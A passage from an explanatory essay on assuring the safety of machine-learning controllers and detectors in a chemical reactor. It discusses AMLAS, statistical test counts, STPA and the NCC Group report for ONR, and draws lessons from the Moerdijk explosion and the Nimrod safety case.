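Chambers also adapts failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), in which a team lists how each component can fail, scores each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, and multiplies the three scores. A vision system that misreads its surroundings scores 9 × 5 × 7 = 315, the highest in the example. Contaminated training data is next at 8 × 3 × 9 = 216. It ranks above a deliberate attack on the sensors, at 10 × 2 × 8 = 160, partly because contamination is harder to notice. The scores are useful for deciding what to discuss first,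 but they are judgements and Chambers gives no data behind them, so they cannot support a claim about how often the vehicle will fail.

The worksheet also needs another step before it can support an assurance case. Some of its actions, such as using explainable AI to check the model's confidence, do not specify a testable result. The row for "drift" recommends adaptive control. This might mean a model that keeps learning in service, which TR 5469 rules out for AI that can affect a safety function. Chambers calls the adapted methods an initial step, suited to simple AI systems, and warns that periodic reviews can miss risks that change over time.

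### From the reactor's hazard to a tested model

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), divides machine learning assurance into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At the end of each stage, the developers write the corresponding part of the assurance case in Goal Structuring Notation. If a later stage reveals a problem, they return to an earlier one.

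Scoping begins by identifying the hazard and how the AI could contribute to it. For the build-up detector, the hazard is the reactor exceeding its safe temperature, and the AI could contribute by underestimating the unreacted feed and leaving the feed valve open. If the relief valve can cope with a runaway reaction of up to 300 kg of unreacted feed, the safety requirement is that the detector stops the feed before that much builds up in the vessel. The requirement is written without reference to neural networks because it would be the same for any technology.

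The developers also need to know how often the detector may fail. Suppose a dangerous build-up starts once in 25 years, and an emergency system that injects a chemical to stop the reaction fails on one demand in a hundred. If the detector also fails on one demand in a hundred, the vessel bursts with a frequency of

$$0.04 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.000004 \text{ per year}$$

which just meets the company's target of 4 in a million. The AI carries part of the claim and the injection system carries the rest. The detector cannot sit in the ordinary control system, however, because IEC 61511 allows a risk reduction of at most 10 there.

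In the next stage, developers translate the safety requirement into something they can measure on a model. Hawkins and colleagues warn of a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they specify, and ask for requirements on both performance and robustness. A performance requirement for the detector might be that it signals within 60 seconds of the unreacted feed passing 200 kg. If feed enters at no more than 1 kg a second and the valve takes four seconds to close, the vessel will hold at most 264 kg of unreacted feed. A robustness requirement might be that the detector still signals in time when a temperature sensor is wrong by up to 2 °C. A detector that kept the valve permanently closed would meet all of these requirements, so the developers also have to limit false alarms.

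The data stage is where AMLAS differs most from ordinary software engineering, because the model learns its behaviour from the data. Hawkins and colleagues ask for four properties, which for the detector could mean:

- relevance: the data come from this reactor, or from a simulator of it with the same sensors;
- completeness: they include every feed composition, impurity level and coolant temperature in the operating domain;
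- accuracy: laboratory samples confirm the amount of unreacted feed to within 10 kg;
- balance: they contain enough build-ups to learn from, although real ones are rare.

A lack of balance in the training data is easy to miss in an average score. Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly from men (93.6%), although doctors would use it for women too. A detector trained almost entirely on normal production could likewise have excellent average accuracy but little ability to recognise a build-up.

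The team divides the data into three sets. Developers train candidate models on the first, compare them on the second, and record the reasons for their choices. An independent team keeps the third set hidden from the developers and uses it for verification, concentrating on difficult cases and the edges of the operating domain. For the detector, the independent team might simulate 299 build-ups and require the valve to close in time in all of them.

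In the deployment stage, developers then install the chosen model on the plant's own hardware and test the whole system in realistic scenarios. The plant also has to monitor whether the assumptions behind the model still hold. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update, so a supplier who follows AMLAS cannot replace the tested detector with a retrained one without testing the whole system again.

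AMLAS assumes that the system's safety requirements are correct. If the hazard study never considered a build-up at 150 °C, the developers could complete all six stages and produce good evidence about a model that protects against a different hazard. Hawkins and colleagues do ask developers to report new failure modes to the system's safety engineers, but this mostly catches problems that show up in the model.

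### A reinforcement learning example

The York guidance focuses on models that learn from labelled examples before installation, which suits the detector. Yokogawa's controllers learn by trial and reward instead. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS to such controllers. They have no fixed data sets, because a controller's actions affect what it encounters next. The developers therefore write a training plan and a test plan, an independent team writes a verification plan, and the simulator has to meet the four data requirements.

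Imrie and colleagues give the example of a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its goal on at least 60% of missions, collide with an obstacle on at most 10%, and average no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, a limit that came from a HAZOP. In the developers' 1,000 random missions, the vehicle reached the goal 60.2% of the time, collided 7.56% of the time and averaged 15.94 steps in unsafe zones. An independent team got similar results from 500 random missions, then ran 250 missions that started close to the obstacle. The vehicle reached the goal on only 57.6% of these and averaged 23.48 steps in unsafe zones, so Imrie and colleagues recommend going back to the data stage and revising the plans.

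The example shows why an independent team should choose some of the tests. The earlier pass was also weaker than it looks. A success rate of 60.2% in 1,000 missions is compatible with a true rate below 58%. The requirement limits the time in unsafe zones on each mission, but the developers checked only the average, which can meet the limit even if many missions exceed 20 steps. The paper also confuses the code for reaching the goal with the code for a collision in its printed formulas. The results look correct, so this is probably a slip in the paper, but a team could easily make the same mistake when translating a real safety requirement into mathematics.

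### From a safety objective to an error rate

The detector makes one decision per demand, so its permitted failure rate comes directly from the layer of protection calculation. Many models produce several outputs for each decision, which makes the link between the error rate per output and the error rate per decision less obvious. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives this link for an aircraft system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a No Entry sign.

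The aircraft's safety assessment allows the system to miss a sign on no more than 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. A camera supplies 12 images during the approach, and a neural network looks for the sign in each. The system confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least 6 images, so it fails if the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of missing the sign is

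$$\sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i} p^{i} (1-p)^{12-i}$$

This equals 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai therefore requires the network to miss at most one image in ten, which lowers the chance of missing the sign to about 5 in 100,000. A network that looks unreliable on single images can thus be part of a fairly reliable system, and its overall accuracy alone would not show whether it was good enough.

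The weak point is the assumption that errors on different images are independent. Consecutive images are similar, and a fixed network always gives the same answer to the same image, so glare that hides the sign in one image may well hide it in the next. In the worst case, the network misses the sign in either all 12 images or none. An error rate of one image in ten then means that the system misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times the target.

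Pai accepts that the images are not independent, but argues that the formula can still be used to set requirements if testers use real sequences of images and also check the top-level target. This is reasonable, but the argument then depends mostly on the top-level check. Showing a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence would take about 15,000 independent approaches to a sign without a miss. Pai also leaves false alarms and confusing signs for later work, and acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic.

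### How many tests are enough

It may seem odd to give a fixed model a failure probability at all. A valve may stick today and move tomorrow, but a fixed model that gets an input wrong will always get it wrong. Pai resolves this by taking the probability from the inputs. If $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 when the model $f$ gives a wrong answer to input $x$ and 0 when it gives a right one, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\, P(x)$$

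where $P(x)$ is how often the input occurs. The failure probability therefore depends on the plant as well as the model.

Testers can estimate it by drawing demands at random from the operating domain. If the model fails with probability $p$, it passes $n$ independent tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident that the failure probability is below $p$, the testers need enough tests to make that chance 5% or less:

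$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

| Failure probability to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

One failure raises the second figure from 299 to 473. These numbers are one of the better reasons for setting requirements on the AI. A learned function that acts on demand is as practical to test as the trip, and a simulator can run 2,995 build-ups fairly easily.

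The result holds only if the tests represent the operating domain. Suppose the detector always fails when the feed contains a certain impurity, which is present in one build-up in a thousand. A set of 299 random tests has about a 74% chance of not including that impurity. The detector would probably pass, and should, since it fails on only one demand in a thousand. Then the plant changes supplier, and the impurity is present in one build-up in ten. The failure probability is now 0.1, ten times the limit, although the model has not changed. If the boundary document leaves out the feed supplier, the plant would have no reason under that document to test again.

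The tests also have to be independent. If engineers make 299 test cases by adding small random changes to records of ten real build-ups, they learn a lot about those ten but little about others. Trying many models on the same tests also weakens the evidence. If developers try 20 models on the same 299 tests, and each model's true failure rate is one demand in a hundred, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck, assuming their errors are unrelated. This is a good reason to hide the verification data from developers, as AMLAS requires, and to use fresh tests after retraining.

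A failure probability below 0.01 is not enough for the detector to earn a safety integrity level. The functional safety standards also set requirements for how developers prevent design errors, and learned models have trouble meeting those requirements.

### Incomplete requirements and untested inputs

Critics doubt that anybody can write adequate requirements for a learned model. Developers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the task. TR 5469 concedes much of this. Training data replaces the specification, so testers cannot trace a behaviour back to a specific statement. Developers also cannot fix one risk in isolation, because data added to reduce it may change how the model handles another. Testers of conventional software can use the program's structure to choose their tests, but a neural network's structure is little help.

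Testers also cannot test every input. Suppose the detector uses eight measurements, and testers try 20 values of each. That makes 25.6 billion combinations, which a computer could check in about seven hours at a million per second. But a build-up depends on what happened earlier, so the model may also need the eight readings from ten minutes before. With 16 inputs, the same check would take about 21 million years, and a camera image has far more than 16 inputs.

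Supporters reply that an assurance case needs enough evidence about the inputs that matter, not a test of every input, just as engineers do not test a relief valve at every possible pressure. TR 5469 ties the choice of those inputs to the hazard analysis. For each hazardous scenario, developers check that the test data include the scenario and its reasonable variations, that there are enough varied examples, and that small changes in the input do not change the result. For some small networks, mathematical proof can also cover the inputs between those tested. Hawkins and colleagues cite work in which researchers used automated solvers to prove that a neural network version of an aircraft collision avoidance system gave consistent alerts across regions of the input space.

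This reply works best for a narrow, fixed model such as the detector. The detector has few inputs, known physical laws limit how they can combine, and a laboratory sample can show whether its answer was right. The reply is weaker for the learned controller, because there may be no agreed right position for a valve at each moment. TR 5469 mentions reinforcement learning as a case where this is difficult. It suggests comparing the AI with a well-tested alternative, or redesigning the system so that safety no longer depends directly on the AI, which would be a move back towards separation.

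The reply does not help with hazards that the study missed, because the choice of tests depends on the study. It also leaves open whether the plant needs a learned model. A conventional heat balance, which compares the heat the feed should have released with the heat the coolant removed, might estimate the build-up well enough, and engineers could check it line by line. Assuring a learned detector is worth the extra work only if the detector catches dangerous build-ups that the heat balance would miss.

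## The case for analysing the whole system of control

A hazard study can miss an accident even when the team examines every component, because the danger may lie in how the components affect one another. Some safety engineers think many serious accidents now happen when people, software and equipment each behave as intended but together cause harm. These engineers would extend the system boundary beyond the reactor and its learned controller to include the operators who supervise the controller, the technicians who maintain its sensors, whoever supplies its data, and the managers who set everyone's priorities.

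### An explosion with working safeguards

In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), makes this case to the process industry. Her main example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands. The plant used conventional automation.

Staff were restarting a reactor after a short stop to replace its catalyst, and they warmed it with liquid ethylbenzene. The ethylbenzene reacted with the catalyst, which everyone had believed impossible, and produced gas. When the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns waste gas, to keep liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The operators thought the start-up was going too slowly and added heat. The pressure then rose faster than the relief devices could release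 it, and the reactor exploded.

The protection system and the relief devices had worked as designed. Leveson traces the accident to decisions made much earlier:

- Scientists had shown that the original catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, but its composition later changed and nobody repeated the test.
- Engineers had configured the control system for normal running, so it gave operators little or no help during start-up.
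- Operators without enough experience wrote the start-up instructions, and no safety engineer reviewed them.
- The control room did not show how quickly the temperature was rising.

Analysing one accident afterwards with Leveson's own method cannot show that the method would have predicted it. The operators also failed to respond to alarms, and a more conventional engineer might blame a poor study of start-up. But the accident is still a problem for anyone who relies on separate protective layers, because one of those layers trapped the gas. It is also a problem for anyone who relies on testing, because the catalyst test was accurate for a catalyst that the plant no longer used. Tests of an AI model can become outdated in the same way when the supplier retrains it.

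### Leveson's accident model

Leveson presented an early version of her model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), in the 2004 paper *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. Under STAMP, an accident happens when a system's controls do not enforce a safety constraint, a condition that must hold, such as "the reactor stays below its safe temperature". This can happen because of a broken valve, a design error, missing information, or conflicting commands from two controllers.

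A controller in this sense can be a person, a program or an organisation. It issues control actions, receives feedback, and chooses its next action using a process model, which is its internal picture of the plant's state (for a person, a mental model). Site managers are controllers because they set production targets and learn about the effects from reports.

Many accidents start when the process model is wrong. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. As it came in to land, its legs vibrated as they unfolded, the sensors registered a touchdown, and the software switched off the engines while the craft was still in the air. The sensors were sensitive by design, and the software responded to their signal as its programmers had specified, but nobody had told the programmers about the vibration.

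A learned controller makes this kind of error harder to find. In a conventional program, engineers can usually look up the variable that holds the estimated temperature. A neural network may not store such an estimate in any one place, so engineers have to infer the network's model of the plant from its behaviour. Leveson expects AI to worsen the problems that automation already causes for operators, though her article gives no example from a plant that uses AI.

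### The example reactor in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on STAMP. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides it into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify loss scenarios. A team can start before detailed drawings exist, while design changes are still cheap.

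In the first step, the people with a stake in the plant agree on the losses they want to prevent. For the reactor, these could be injury or death, damage to the plant, a toxic release and lost production. The team then lists the hazards that could lead to them:

- the reactor is above its safe temperature;
- the vessel holds more than 300 kg of unreacted feed, the relief valve's limit;
- the vessel is overfilled.

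Leveson and Thomas suggest listing no more than about seven to ten hazards and leaving individual components out of them. The team reverses each hazard to make a constraint, for example that the vessel must never hold more than 300 kg of unreacted feed. The team can also write a constraint for what must happen if the vessel exceeds that limit. Even this short list includes the unreacted feed that was missing from the small assurance case.

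The second step is to model the control structure, usually as a diagram with each controller above whatever it controls. Commands run down the diagram and feedback runs up. For the reactor, it would contain at least the following:

| Controller | Control actions | Feedback received |
|---|---|---|
| Site management | Set production targets, approve changes, fund maintenance | Output figures, incident reports |
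| Purchasing staff | Choose the feed supplier | Prices, delivery certificates |
| Model supplier | Retrain the model, install it | Logged plant data |
| Technicians | Calibrate sensors, switch off the trip for testing | Work orders, test results |
| Operators | Switch the learned controller on or off, answer alarms | Screens, alarms |
| Learned controller | Raise or reduce coolant flow, raise or reduce feed rate | Temperature, pressure, flows |
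| Trip | Shut off the feed | Its own temperature sensor |

The diagram shows who can send a command, without assuming that anyone obeys it. Just drawing it can expose problems. Here the purchasing staff choose the feed but never hear how it behaves in the reactor, and nobody tells the model supplier when the feed changes.

### Four ways to get one command wrong

In the third step, the team asks when each control action would be unsafe. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) lists four kinds of hazardous control action. The table applies them to the learned controller's command "reduce coolant flow".

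| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller does not give a command that safety requires | The reactor is too cold and feed keeps arriving, but the controller leaves the coolant flow high | Too much unreacted feed |
| The controller gives an unsafe command | The controller reduces coolant flow when the vessel already holds a lot of unreacted feed | Overheating |
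| The controller gives the command too early, too late or out of order | To slow production, the controller reduces the coolant before it reduces the feed | Overheating |
| The controller stops too soon or continues too long | The controller keeps reducing coolant flow after a cold reactor has warmed up | Overheating |

A team that thinks only about overheating could easily miss the case where the controller leaves the coolant flow high, because plenty of coolant sounds safe. The table also shows that when the vessel is cold and full of unreacted feed, it is dangerous both to warm it and to leave it cold while more feed arrives. The controller has to stop the feed first, and a controller rewarded for steady production may never have learned to do that.

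The fourth step asks why an unsafe control action might occur. Suppose the controller reduces the coolant when the vessel already holds a lot of unreacted feed. One loss scenario runs as follows:

1. The plant changes its feed supplier. The new feed contains more of an inhibitor, a substance that holds back the reaction until the reaction has consumed it, than any batch in the training data.
2. Almost none of the feed reacts, so the vessel starts to cool. At 0.5 kg a second, 300 kg of unreacted feed builds up in about ten minutes.
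3. In the training data, a falling temperature nearly always meant too much cooling, so the controller reduces the coolant flow.
4. The controller's temperature sensor reads 2 °C low, which is within the plant's tolerance. The controller therefore reduces the flow more than it otherwise would.
5. The inhibitor runs out, and the accumulated feed reacts all at once with little coolant flowing.
6. The alarm and the trip both act on time, but the vessel bursts anyway, because it already holds too much unreacted feed.

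The team would then look further up the control structure. The purchasing staff may have accepted the feed because it met a specification that chemists wrote before the plant had a learned controller. The technicians may have postponed calibrating the sensor to avoid interrupting production. The procedure for approving changes may cover new equipment but not new raw materials.

From this scenario, the team can derive constraints for several controllers:

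- The learned controller must not reduce coolant flow while the vessel may hold more than 150 kg of unreacted feed.
- If the vessel may hold more than that, the learned controller must stop the feed.
- Nobody may send feed from a new source to the reactor until someone has checked it against the operating domain.

The 150 kg limit is a design choice that leaves a margin below 300 kg. To stay within the limit, the controller needs an estimate of the unreacted feed, which it does not currently receive. A conventional heat balance or a learned build-up detector could provide this estimate.

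The earlier HAZOP row listed a low sensor reading and an unfamiliar feed as separate causes of low coolant flow. The STPA scenario combines them and shows why the safeguards would not help even if they worked. A good HAZOP team could find the same accident, for example by applying the guide word "as well as" to the feed composition, but the standard worksheet gives the team less reason to ask about purchasing.

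### The AI-modulated system

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), has received similar advice about AI. Adelard, a safety consultancy that is part of NCC Group, wrote *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) under contract for ONR. The report recommends that developers consider the whole "AI-modulated system" before they focus on the AI component. This term covers the people, organisations and technology whose combined behaviour the AI influences. The report rejects the more common phrase "AI-enabled" because that phrase assumes the AI is beneficial before anyone has shown that it is.

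NCC Group places three groups of elements inside the system:

- **Design:** the training data, the training process, the model's designers and testers, and the analysis of which tasks people and AI will perform.
- **Operation:** the model and the software around it, monitors, sensors, actuators, operators, connected computer systems, the people who enter data, and anyone nearby whom the system could harm.
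- **Organisation:** the requirements, AI suppliers, cloud services, the staff who accept the system into service, its governance and the safety case itself.

Wider regulation and policy, ethical frameworks and the public are outside the boundary. The boundary is not completely sharp, because the system's governance is inside it and includes regulators' involvement in introducing the system.

The analysis includes the design work because training determines what the model does, and even reordering the training data can significantly alter the result. A boundary around the installed software would therefore leave out most of what explains its behaviour.

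NCC Group also avoids treating AI misbehaviour as an ordinary component failure, because it can be unclear whether a strange output is an error if nobody specified the right output for every input. It uses a medical analogy instead. A *pathology* is an unwanted behaviour, such as hallucination (plausible but false output), confirmation bias or data drift, where conditions move away from the training data. Its *causes* are problems in the algorithm, data or software that developers failed to prevent or detect. Its *symptoms* are whatever people or other equipment can observe.

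For the reactor, the cause could be training data without high-inhibitor feed, the pathology would be data drift, and the symptom might be coolant flow that is unusually low for the amount of feed. Some pathologies have no visible symptom, because a wrong answer can look reasonable. Pathologies also vary with the type of AI. For example, an image classifier does not hallucinate, but it can consistently rely on the wrong feature.

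This vocabulary helps a team discuss cases where nothing has broken, but the team cannot yet use it to show that its own list is complete. That would require a broad collection of pathologies and matching guide words, and NCC Group calls for further research to build one.

The consultants would use STAMP, the model underlying STPA, alongside older methods. In their proposed process, a team first considers several possible boundaries, then models the system from different perspectives, including its architecture, the operators' tasks, the supply chain and the control relationships that STAMP describes. HAZOP guide words suit components and data flows, while broader prompts can cover problems such as operators trusting the AI too much. The team also decides in advance what should prompt it to repeat the analysis.

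NCC Group bases this advice on a pessimistic view of testing. It shares the critics' doubts about incomplete requirements and untested inputs, and considers it currently infeasible for an AI component to match the reliability of conventional software in all but the simplest applications. The case for using AI must therefore rest mainly on the system around it. This is expert opinion, not the result of new experiments. A narrow function such as the build-up detector might be simple enough to be an exception, but the learned controller probably isn't.

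### RL-STPA and the simulated drone

STPA normally relies on analysts to explain why a controller might issue an unsafe command. This is difficult with reinforcement learning, where a neural network converts measurements directly into actions. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) replaces part of the analysts' reasoning with experiments.

The controller is trained on the whole task but tested on separate parts. Analysts divide the task into phases using time, expert knowledge and groups of situations in which the controller behaves similarly. They look for the four kinds of unsafe control action in each phase, then add disturbances to the simulation, such as random sensor noise, delayed readings, slow actuators, wind and fog, to find out when these actions occur. They can use the results to restrict where the controller operates, or to change its rewards and training before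 testing it again.

The demonstration used a simulated delivery drone flying through a forest. It had to stay at least 0.25 m from obstacles, and violating that distance was one of the listed hazards. After 20 million training steps, the researchers divided its mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They reported results for obstacle avoidance from 20 flights in each condition. The drone got past a single tree on every flight in still air and in a breeze of 2.25 metres per second. Its success rate fell to 95% at 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. The success rate was 90% with a cluster of three trees and no wind.

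Senczyszyn and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with wind up to 4.5 metres per second. Even in still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the 0.25 m limit, so one of their own hazards occurred on flights they counted as successful. At 4.5 metres per second, one of 20 flights failed, so the true failure rate could be as high as about 22% at 95% confidence. The study is more convincing as a way of finding weaknesses, because it showed that wind was a serious problem and that the drone often corrected its course by the wrong amount. The researchers then added wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close, but did not report whether these changes worked.

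The method cannot guarantee finding every loss scenario. It can miss rare cases, a simulation may differ from the real world, and a link between wind and crashes does not explain what happens inside the network. People still have to choose the phases.

Senczyszyn and colleagues did not try RL-STPA on a process plant. A team could adapt it to the reactor by testing steady production, changes in production rate, new feed batches and the return from conventional control as separate phases. It would have to choose the disturbances carefully, because random sensor noise averages out over time and would not reproduce a sensor that always reads 2 °C low. The team would also need to combine disturbances, because the loss scenario above involves both the sensor and the feed. Testing every combination of six disturbances at ten levels each, with 20 runs per combination, would take 20 million simulated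 runs.

Leveson says that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry but less so in process plants, where scientific evaluation is only beginning. The process-industry comparison she considers most useful concerned a fertiliser plant with conventional automation. Neither that comparison nor the drone study tests STPA on a learned controller in a plant.

### Cost and dependence on the analysts

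Critics object that such a broad analysis takes too much work. The reactor's control structure has 16 control actions if each direction of a valve counts separately. Checking each for four kinds of error gives 64 entries, many of which will need several loss scenarios. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, and therefore a poor fit for fast-moving software development.

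The objection is weaker for a plant that could explode, because it already has to pay for a hazard study. Leveson reports that STPA has cost less than other standard methods in other industries, especially once staff have experience with it. She also reports that the STPA team at the fertiliser plant was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, but says that proper cost comparisons with HAZOP are still needed.

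Language models can help list hazards. Hong and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to suggest hazards for a much simpler product, an app that recommends hiking trails, and the work took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars. But somebody still has to decide which suggestions matter, and much of the expertise lies in that judgement.

A more serious problem is that the results depend on the analysts. If the team leaves the purchasing staff out of the reactor's control structure, none of the later steps will lead it to the change of feed. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that people need training and practice with a qualified instructor to become proficient. As a partial remedy, Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, offers a formal structure for loss scenarios, intended to help beginners who get stuck and to let reviewers look for gaps. This should make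 the fourth step more consistent between teams, but it cannot reveal a controller that the team left out of the control structure in the second step.

### No failure probabilities

STPA deliberately does not estimate how often a loss scenario will occur. Leveson and Thomas argue that a probability makes sense only for events that follow a statistical pattern, and that software and human behaviour do not. They also distrust probability calculations for hardware. The maker of the lithium-ion batteries in the Boeing 787 estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

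The battery example shows that an estimate can be badly wrong and that its assumptions need checking, but not that a plant can do without one. The company has to decide whether the reactor's trip needs a risk reduction factor of 25 or 2,500, and it cannot get that number from STPA. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could cause, but this gives every scenario that bursts the vessel the same rank, however likely it is. Nuclear sites in Britain must show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, which also requires some idea of how large the risks are.

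NCC Group takes the more practical position that an AI model's failures should be treated as random, because engineers usually cannot describe precisely which inputs cause them. This is close to Pai's approach.

The two kinds of analysis work best together. The layer of protection calculation for the reactor reached the target of 4 in a million per year by giving credit to the operator, the trip and the relief valve. In the inhibitor scenario, none of them prevents the explosion. Even if that scenario happened only once in 1,000 years, its frequency would be 250 times the target. Analysts can use STPA to find a scenario missing from the calculation, then use the calculation to work out how rare that scenario would have to be to meet the target. Neither method gives the scenario's actual frequency, which the plant would have to estimate from data on feed batches, sensor errors and the controller's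 response.

### Deciding where the boundary stops

If the boundary includes everyone who can influence the reactor, it may never end. The purchasing staff depend on the feed manufacturer, which depends on its own suppliers. Hong and colleagues deliberately looked beyond the usual limits of STPA when they analysed the trail app, and they identified 20 groups of people with a stake in it, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. After merging similar entries, they still had 50 hazards, at least five times the number that Leveson and Thomas recommend, and they designed controls for only three of them.

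Leveson and Thomas recommend that the team begin with a simple control structure, add detail only where it is useful, and include only the parts over which the system's designers have some control. At a nuclear power station, for example, the wind may carry radioactive material towards a city. The designers can control the release but not the wind, so the release is the hazard and the wind is part of the surroundings.

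An assurance case needs a firmer limit than "some control", since a contract can give a plant some influence over almost any supplier. One workable rule is to include people whose decisions the plant can directly constrain, and to state an assumption, and a way to check it, for anything beyond them. The feed manufacturer would then remain outside the reactor's boundary. The case would assume a maximum inhibitor content, and the plant would test each delivery before using it.

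This rule puts site management inside the boundary, where constraints are hardest to enforce. The team can write that nobody may postpone a sensor calibration to meet a production target, but the manager who sets the target may also approve and pay for the analysis. Outside oversight may not solve this. According to Leveson, government inspectors at Moerdijk checked that the company had the right documented procedures but made only a few spot checks of whether staff followed them.

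## Does a documented hazard analysis show that a plant is safe?

Documented procedures did not prevent the explosion at Moerdijk, and a documented hazard analysis does not guarantee safety either. It shows that a team considered certain hazards and accepted certain safeguards. The plant is safe only if the team listed the hazards that matter and described the safeguards correctly, and the document alone cannot establish either. Some critics think an assurance case built on the analysis makes missing hazards and incorrectly described safeguards harder to notice.

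### Arguing for a conclusion

Leveson is the best known of these critics. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016), she points out that certifiers differ greatly in how they decide whether a system is safe enough and what evidence they require. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists her objections to safety cases, starting with confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached.

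Confirmation bias could easily arise at the reactor. The engineers start from the claim that the reactor is acceptably safe with the learned controller, then look for evidence to support each part of that claim. They test the trip, time the feed valve and calculate the flow through the relief valve. These checks are useful, but the task doesn't require the engineers to ask whether the vessel could burst with all three safeguards working. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research suggesting that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias.

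Reviewers may be biased too. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a safety engineers' mailing list, Ladkin (2014) quotes a colleague on Leveson's view of safety cases. According to the colleague, Leveson thinks a safety case leads the regulator to adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when it should be their adversary.

Leveson also doubts that an unbiased team would find enough with the older methods. In her lecture slides, *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security*, she states that traditional analyses do not provide the information needed to prevent losses in complex systems that rely on software. She developed the alternative she recommends, so her opinion needs support from independent comparisons.

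### What the Nimrod safety case missed

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, killing all 14 people on board. The British government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate. His report, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* (2009), concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and entered a compartment called a dry bay, where a hot-air duct ignited it. According to *MASSC Issue 3*, a British military manual on safety cases for aircraft, there is at least an even chance that no component failed.

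Manufacturer BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team compiled the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005. The manual describes several errors about one compartment, and people who flew or maintained the aircraft could have corrected most of them.

| What the safety case contained | What was true | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protects the bay | The bay had neither | Anyone who looked inside the bay |
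| The hot-air duct operates only while the engines start | It operated throughout the flight, to supply extra air conditioning | Aircrew |
| Insulation keeps the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition | Maintenance staff |
| A fuel coupling leaks once in a million flying hours | The fleet had about 30 coupling leaks a year by 1988 | Anyone who read the maintenance records |
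| Nothing about fuel from a valve just ahead of the bay | Fuel had already come out of that valve during refuelling and re-entered the fuselage further back | Anyone who read the incident reports |

The leak estimate was far too low. If it applied to a whole aircraft, a fleet would have to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks, which would mean keeping about 3,400 aircraft in the air day and night.

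The hazard list included a fire started by the duct, as hazard H73. BAE Systems had not assessed it properly and had left it "open" and "unclassified". It had left 40% of all the hazards open and 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave found that the company deliberately did not disclose this at the handover meetings in 2004, and that the ministry's team later graded H73 as tolerable on an unrealistic basis. According to Army Technology, the team's leader said afterwards that the explosion risk, graded "improbable", should have had a higher grade, which would have led to further action.

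Haddon-Cave attributes much of this to a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case thought they were documenting what they already knew. But 30 years without a fire of this kind is weak evidence, because at 95% confidence it is compatible with a true rate as high as one fire every ten years across the fleet. A learned controller will rarely have run the same version of its model for even that long.

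The people who wrote the Nimrod safety case also worked too far from the aircraft. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave says that nobody at the Nimrod's home base helped write it and very few people there knew it existed. MIT's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses the Nimrod as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but do little to make it safe.

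The route from the valve to the bay is an example of a zonal hazard. Jones and Wilson (2016), in *Guidance on the Conduct of Aircraft Zonal Hazard Analysis (ZHA)*, define this as an unsafe interaction between two systems that arises from their relative positions. A HAZOP can miss such hazards because the team works from drawings that show how pipes connect, but often not what is next to them. At the reactor, for example, a coolant pipe might run above the cabinet that holds the trip's logic. A leak could then both reduce the cooling and disable the trip.

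### Recording doubts and counter-evidence

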